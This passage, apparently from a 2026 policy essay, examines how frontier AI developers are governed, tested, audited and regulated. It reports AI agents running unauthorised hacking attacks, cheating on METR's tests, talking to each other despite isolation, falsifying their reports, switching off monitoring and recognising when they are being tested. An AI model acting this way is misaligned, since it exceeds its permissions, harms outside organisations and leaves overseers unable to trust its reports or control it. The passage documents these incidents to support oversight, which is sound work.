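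The prospectus is reassuring about investors. Founder LLC outvotes every outside shareholder on general matters. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. In June, Gioino could still describe Anthropic's mission as one that Wall Street could veto, and Jesse Fried preferred the trust to OpenAI's structure because of that veto. If Mowshowitz is right, that power has since moved to the founders and their staff, which weakens Fried's argument for the trust because the investors who bear the cost of caution can no longer end it.

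The critic was right that somebody could overrule the trust, but "powerless" is an overstatement. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and nobody else can readily remove the directors it chooses, so it can change what the company does. Its influence would be greatest if the founders disagreed among themselves or the staff sided with the trustees against them, and least when founders and employees both want to go faster, which may be when the public most needs the trust.

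Filings can't show whether the trustees would risk such a fight, and their slowness in filling a vacant seat is not encouraging. Control of the votes also doesn't remove financial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Even if no shareholder could vote them out, directors who held back a profitable model would have to consider those bills. For now they have room to hold one back, since Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale added more.

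### If the pressure came from a government

Anthropic built the trust to resist pressure from shareholders. The 2023 announcement discusses threats to national security and the need to protect models well enough to withstand a hostile state, but not what the trustees should do if the US government pressured the company.

The trustees could help Anthropic's leaders refuse a government's demand and keep their jobs. If a defence ministry wanted Anthropic to drop a limit on how its model may be used, it could threaten to stop buying from the company, and the threat alone could lower the share price. In an ordinary company, investors might then replace the directors with people willing to give in, and the ministry would get its way without issuing an order. Anthropic's investors can't do that, because they control neither the trust's four seats nor the founders' three. The trustees could also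 remove one of their own directors who wanted to give in.

The trust does not protect Anthropic from government action. It has no vote on government purchasing, so it could not have stopped the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. The board and managers decide whether the company goes to court. If a law or a judge orders Anthropic to do something, its directors must comply or appeal, whoever chose them. The trustees' right to advance warning might help if officials demanded a copy of a powerful model, but only if the charter's wording covers that kind of transfer and no secrecy order prevents the company from telling the trustees.

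The trustees might not want to resist a government. Their purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and a trustee could believe that working with an elected government serves that purpose better than leaving the work to a less careful rival. Anthropic looked for trustees with expertise in national security and public policy. People with that background are well placed to judge a government's claims, but some may also be more inclined to accept them.

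A trustee with no financial interest in Anthropic may still not be independent of the state. The first two departures from the trust both involved public policy. Matheny's organisation advised the government, and Christiano went to work for it. A government has no vote on who becomes a trustee, but it can offer trustees jobs that they cannot combine with the role, or make life difficult for the institutions that employ them. The Class T share does not protect trustees from either kind of influence.

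## What can outside testers find, and what do they miss?

Trustees and directors learn about a model mostly from the people who built it. Outside testers can examine the model itself, and in 2026 they reported dangerous behaviour that was hard to reconcile with a developer's account. But they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them, often shortly before a release. Some of the year's worst behaviour happened inside the companies, with no outsider observing.

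### Who does the testing

No single organisation tests for every danger. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete without help. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and succeeded the US AI Safety Institute.

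Developers also bring in smaller specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes work by three of them. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the model's abilities in biology. Irregular, a private firm, tested how well the model could hack. Another firm, Gray Swan, tried to mislead the model with malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

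### What the tester signs

An outside test starts with an agreement, which binds only the developer that signs it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. By informal understanding, OpenAI would check the report for trade secrets, not for unwelcome conclusions, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Even so, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carries the same notice, so such terms look routine.

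METR defends such agreements because they let developers share technical details they would otherwise withhold. METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments, but it accepts free use of their models.

### What the tester gets

A tester who has only the version that customers use can find out whether the safeguards hold, but can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is withholding it. Testers therefore ask for a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave METR such a version, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the company's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

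SecureBio received versions of GPT-6 Astra with and without safeguards. According to OpenAI, the version without safeguards could rebuild biological AI models from published papers to 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored about the same on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. A tester with only the public version might have seen little of this, because the model would have refused some of the work.

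Access to a model still doesn't show a tester how the company trained it or what it has done when used internally. OpenAI told METR about some internal incidents, but METR could not search for others. METR also concluded that nobody can check in an ordinary pre-release test whether training is teaching models to hide misbehaviour better, because this requires deep access to internal systems.

Outside testers also have little time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Outsiders who wanted to study Astra with that warning in mind had 27 days before OpenAI released it. A single attempt at AISI's hardest exercise typically took the model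 almost two days.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested both what Astra was able to do and what it would do unasked.

AISI's tests of ability include 95 narrow cyber tasks, described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these networks, which had weak defences. AISI then built harder ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had beaten the hardest simulation so far. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

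Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons AISI gave for caution: it had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. The comparison between models is probably sounder than the absolute result, because Sol failed the same exercise. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

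AISI gave Astra a security exercise to see whether it would attack anything outside the exercise without being asked. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

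A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra often asked for permission first. The only reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval.

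AISI then told Astra more plainly that anything not on the list was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. That is about 8%, still a high rate for something the instructions forbid.

OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, was more reassuring. It rated Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's figure covers everyday work, while AISI modelled its scenarios on recent incidents. Most customers will probably never see the behaviour AISI saw. But the Hugging Face attack also grew out of a security exercise, and an average over coding tasks is weak evidence of how a model behaves in one.

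### From 11.3 hours to more than 270

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol made this method unreliable by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because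 the exclusion left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgement may well be right, but the outside check depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

The cheating was an important finding. METR published its report on 26 June, and within two weeks OpenAI had started the internal security test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol was one of the models in that test. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by a model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because this suggested it would also catch worse ones. METR knew about both the cheating and the concealment,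 but in its report it did not foresee what hundreds of agents might do together.

### Who tells the public

AISI tested Astra before its release but published the results on unrequested attacks only on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began receiving the model. OpenAI reported SecureBio's results in its own system card. Irregular published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which it thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing. A firm that depends on developers for access has a reason to stay on good terms with them, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

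It helps to have more than one tester. In Irregular's tests, Astra improved on the easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none of the "elite" ones. That report alone would suggest that the model had clear limits, but AISI's December result alone would suggest that it had outgrown the tests.

### Why a clean result proves little about rare faults

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, at random. The chance that a tester sees it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 100 runs that is 9.5%, so the tester will miss the fault about nine times out of ten.

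If a tester sees no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, 100 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time, so statisticians usually treat higher failure rates as implausible. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Highest plausible failure rate if every run is clean |
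|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

If customers run the model a million times a day, this fault will occur about 1,000 times a day. The same caution applies to AISI's result for GPT-5.5. If AISI had seen no attacks in 50 runs, for example, the true rate could still have been almost 6%, close to the rate it found for GPT-5.6 Sol.

More runs give testers more certainty, but they cost money. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $429. At that price, 3,000 runs of a single scenario would cost about $1.3 million.

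Good testers choose scenarios where they expect trouble, as AISI did when it built scenarios from earlier incidents. A fault that is rare in ordinary use may then appear in a third of the runs, which is the main reason a few hundred runs can find anything. But the results no longer show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, and the approach does little to find failures that nobody has imagined. AISI called the search for such failures an urgent and open technical question, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

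### Tests that reached real organisations

Realistic tests of a model's hacking ability can lead to actual break-ins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own security evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

AISI had a similar accident while comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no real-world harm. It had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would, and it had switched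 off the classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and AISI accepted that this may have contributed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second outside tester disclosed its own incidents the same day.

These accidents weaken the case for simply admitting more testers. Each new tester adds a place where a dangerous model runs with its safeguards off, and the tester's staff may have less experience containing such a model than the developer's staff. The remedy is to isolate the test from outside systems, as AISI did when it ran its December exercise without internet access.

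### Models that recognise a test

Isolation makes a test safer but less realistic, so a model may detect that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation. AISI called this problem the main limitation of its results on Astra, because the model may have behaved differently after detecting the simulation.

A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. AISI thought that awareness of the simulation might explain some of Astra's attacks. But agents had already attacked a real company in July, so that awareness is not a reason to dismiss the result. AISI considered it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

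In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and argues that future versions will probably always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course. METR says it may become more worried if later models show far fewer bad tendencies, because the models may have learned to hide them. Good test results therefore become weaker evidence of safety as models get better at recognising tests, though bad results are still informative.

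### Six days inside OpenAI

Testing a model just before release also comes too late to prevent harm from its internal use. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used an internal OpenAI model. OpenAI has since required its Astra models to pass alignment tests, which it runs itself, before staff can use them widely.

After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders look at its records. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, took no payment, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they asked questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

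In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established much that a test of the finished model could not have shown. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their accounts of their own actions.

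Even this access had serious gaps. The investigators had about 1,300 very long records, far too many to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could cover and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own handling of the investigation and the fixes it planned. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents under investigation did in one week of July, but could not tell whether it would happen again.

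OpenAI could also remove private information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR later called for investigations into root causes, such as whether particular training runs had taught the agents to behave this way, and into whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could work faster because they would already know the company's systems. But they too would need the company's consent unless a law required it to admit them.

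That dependence can affect what testers write. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Air-accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, because an airline cannot refuse to let them in.

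## Who can make a developer act on what testers find?

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot ground aircraft. It doesn't need that power because the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether other aircraft of the same type may keep flying. People who test AI models also lack the power to enforce their findings, but it is much less clear who could act on them if the developer didn't want to. The developer may have promised to stop, the testers may have a contract, or a law may apply.

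### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It removed that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

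Anthropic has a reasonable prisoner's dilemma argument for changing its promise to pause, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But such a promise only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic could withdraw this one without anyone's consent.

Seven months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch date. But OpenAI's own staff found the fault and its own managers acted on it, so the case is no evidence that an outsider could have made OpenAI do so. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for testing by 1 December, so its caution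 may have set it back by weeks rather than by a whole generation of models.

Whether a company breaks a promise or makes a sacrifice, it may be doing what its managers think best at the time. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as a statement that the company will admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A month later, Anthropic went somewhat further by deciding to delay training its next model. But Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI, which would make a long pause hard to explain to those investors.

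### What the embedded evaluators signed

A contract is harder to withdraw, at least until it expires. In September Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the private negotiations who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

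Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with "employee-like access".

Six METR employees now have Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval before they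 publish anything.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). The table compares four of the agreements with the two companies.

| Evaluator | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
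|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold material and chooses which staff they interview | OpenAI can request redactions |
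| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI grants. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. Such work may well make the models safer, but it is a weak check on the people who build them.

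Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted "scoped rules of access", as it describes them in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

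Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) METR's work at Anthropic would probably fail that standard too, since Anthropic chose METR and can redact its reports. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the assessors are credible, but he thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. His verdict seems fairer, particularly as Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, though they have not yet settled its terms.

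### Publishing without the evidence

METR's access to Anthropic soon led to its 5 November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

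This reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could make the race worse. But secrecy also serves the company's commercial interests. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and METR was very unsure how to interpret much of it.

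Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a safety warning in a meeting, and there is no record of the meeting. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the accusation. The rule protects the company from mistaken gossip, but it also protects managers who avoid putting awkward conversations in writing.

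In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely give software companies this time because attackers can use a published flaw. The case for delay is weaker when testers find that a model should not be on sale, because customers may be using it without knowing about the finding.

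### A right to speak, but no veto

None of these agreements gives an evaluator the power to delay a release or stop a training run. Evaluators can try to persuade the company or embarrass it, and both can work. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour and found several new weaknesses. A developer has good reason to fix such weaknesses, but evaluators need more than persuasion when the fix is expensive.

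Transluce has the most promising way to turn a finding into an order. It will give its complete, unredacted findings, including anything about internal models that it can't publish, to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. This would give the committee more of the independent information it lacks. But the committee has no duty to act on what Transluce reports, and the public may never learn that it chose not to.

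### What the law requires

A developer can lobby against a law but can't withdraw it. In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026). Bills that would have required this have stalled in Congress.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged in a voluntary accord with the White House to maintain internal controls and work with outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force. Lee and Hedlin add that it includes no duty to report to a regulator and no reporting deadlines, and that it seems to leave most of the testing to the companies.

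The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's much stronger earlier pledge. The accord's vague official promise may have given the company a way to retreat from that precise pledge.

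Several rules have legal force or soon will. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover large frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of models it classes as posing systemic risk.

| Rule | Main duties | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
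| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test the riskiest models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California and New York mostly require developers to tell the truth about safety practices that the developers choose themselves. California's SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030 that was in an earlier draft. New York's RAISE Act lost a more important provision, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the version the legislature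 passed in June 2025, but the governor's amendments removed it.

Two other California proposals deal with auditors. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused, an incentive instead of the fines used in other laws. AB 1405, also from 2025, would make AI auditors register with a state agency from January 2027 and let the public report misconduct by them, but it would not require anyone to commission an audit. Neither bill would give a state official a say in how the Pentagon uses a model.

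The European law comes closest to giving a regulator the powers that aviation regulators have. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Companies that sign the accompanying industry code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they launch a model. The law may not apply at all to a model that a company uses only inside an American laboratory, though such a model took part in the Hugging Face attack.

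The size of the fines matters too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its finances, so it took in the equivalent of New York's largest fine about every 24 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue over four such quarters would be about $2 billion. A company might treat New York's fine as a routine expense, but the European fine would be large enough to get its directors' attention.

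### Where the military stands

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a general-purpose model that a developer also sells to civilians, but not an army's own use of that model. Other public bodies, such as police forces and welfare offices, have no general exemption.

California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a federal agency could write terms that override the state's rules. New York could do little more to resist, because the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations. New York can demand safety documents from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it can't order the Pentagon to stop using a model. Congress could also replace all of these state laws with a weaker federal one.

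The White House accord binds neither the companies nor the government, so a military exemption would make no difference to it.

### Enforcement after the harm

Prosecutors can take a developer to court without a law about AI audits. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

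The suit rests on two older ideas. As CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports, Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure its tests and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents and calls OpenAI's safety assurances deceptive. If the court agrees that the assurances were deceptive, companies will find it harder to ignore their voluntary promises, because a customer or an official could hold them to what they advertised. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

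A court order would bind OpenAI far more firmly than any evaluator's report could. But the court can act only on what Bonta proves, long after the attack, and it may take years. The suit could also make companies less candid, because it draws on OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. Other developers may respond by writing less down, unless the law also punishes failure to disclose.

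Regulators would also need skilled staff and computing power. Lee and Hedlin report that the US Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while the UK's AISI has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times the American centre's yearly budget, although donors may spread that money over several years. Without a larger budget, a federal agency with new powers would probably have to rely for most of its expertise on the organisations that developers already invite to test their models.

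### Who pays the auditor?

In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. A firm that sells a developer's products has a reason to want them to look safe, even if, like Accenture, it is too large to depend on one client's fee.

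A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence of what such incentives do. Gujarat required its more polluting factories to choose and pay an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for some factories and not others.

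The researchers divided 473 factories at random. The 240 in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then returned to a random sample of these factories and repeated the measurements, so auditors knew somebody might catch a false reading. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

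Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories.

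The experiment shows that the same kind of auditor can give very different answers depending on who chooses, pays and checks them. It can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers made several at once. A pool that paid AI auditors but still let developers choose them might achieve much less.

Parts of the design would transfer easily. A public agency or industry body could choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund financed by developers, as Lee and Hedlin recommend. A second team could repeat some of the first team's tests. Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure soot, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers.

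Measurement is a bigger obstacle. An engineer who returns to a chimney can repeat the reading with the same kind of instrument and compare it with a legal limit. AI has no such agreed limit, and as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, a result can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Two honest auditors could therefore reach very different results, which makes it difficult to reward accuracy or punish bias.

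Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down. It tended to reserve its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why those factories cut their pollution most. Even with honest audits, the US federal government would have no comparable power over AI developers.

Paying auditors from a pool would not make them independent if developers still controlled access. An AI developer can decline to invite METR back, whereas factories in Gujarat could not turn away the auditors assigned to them. METR was unpaid, but it says in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that because it needs good relations with companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes held back an unflattering claim.

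## How would an AI treaty be checked and enforced?

Gujarat's auditors could enter a factory because the state backed them and could close the factory. No government has that power over another, so states that want to inspect each other's data centres must agree on the terms. Their treaty has to specify which activity it limits and at what threshold, who inspects, what happens to a party that cheats, and how a party can leave.

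### From a blog post to a draft treaty

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer deploys a model. Companies would adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, but it predicts that several overlapping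 institutions will emerge instead of one agency.

OpenAI's post included no figure for the threshold and no penalty for violations. The missing penalty matters because the IAEA can't punish violations either. It refers them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fill these gaps in a later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their treaty would therefore stop progress towards it, potentially for decades, which is far more than Amodei or the signers of the July letter asked for. The draft also caps computing power, an idea already proposed in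 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

| | OpenAI's 2023 proposal | Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Activity limited | Projects that could lead to superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that makes training cheaper or more powerful |
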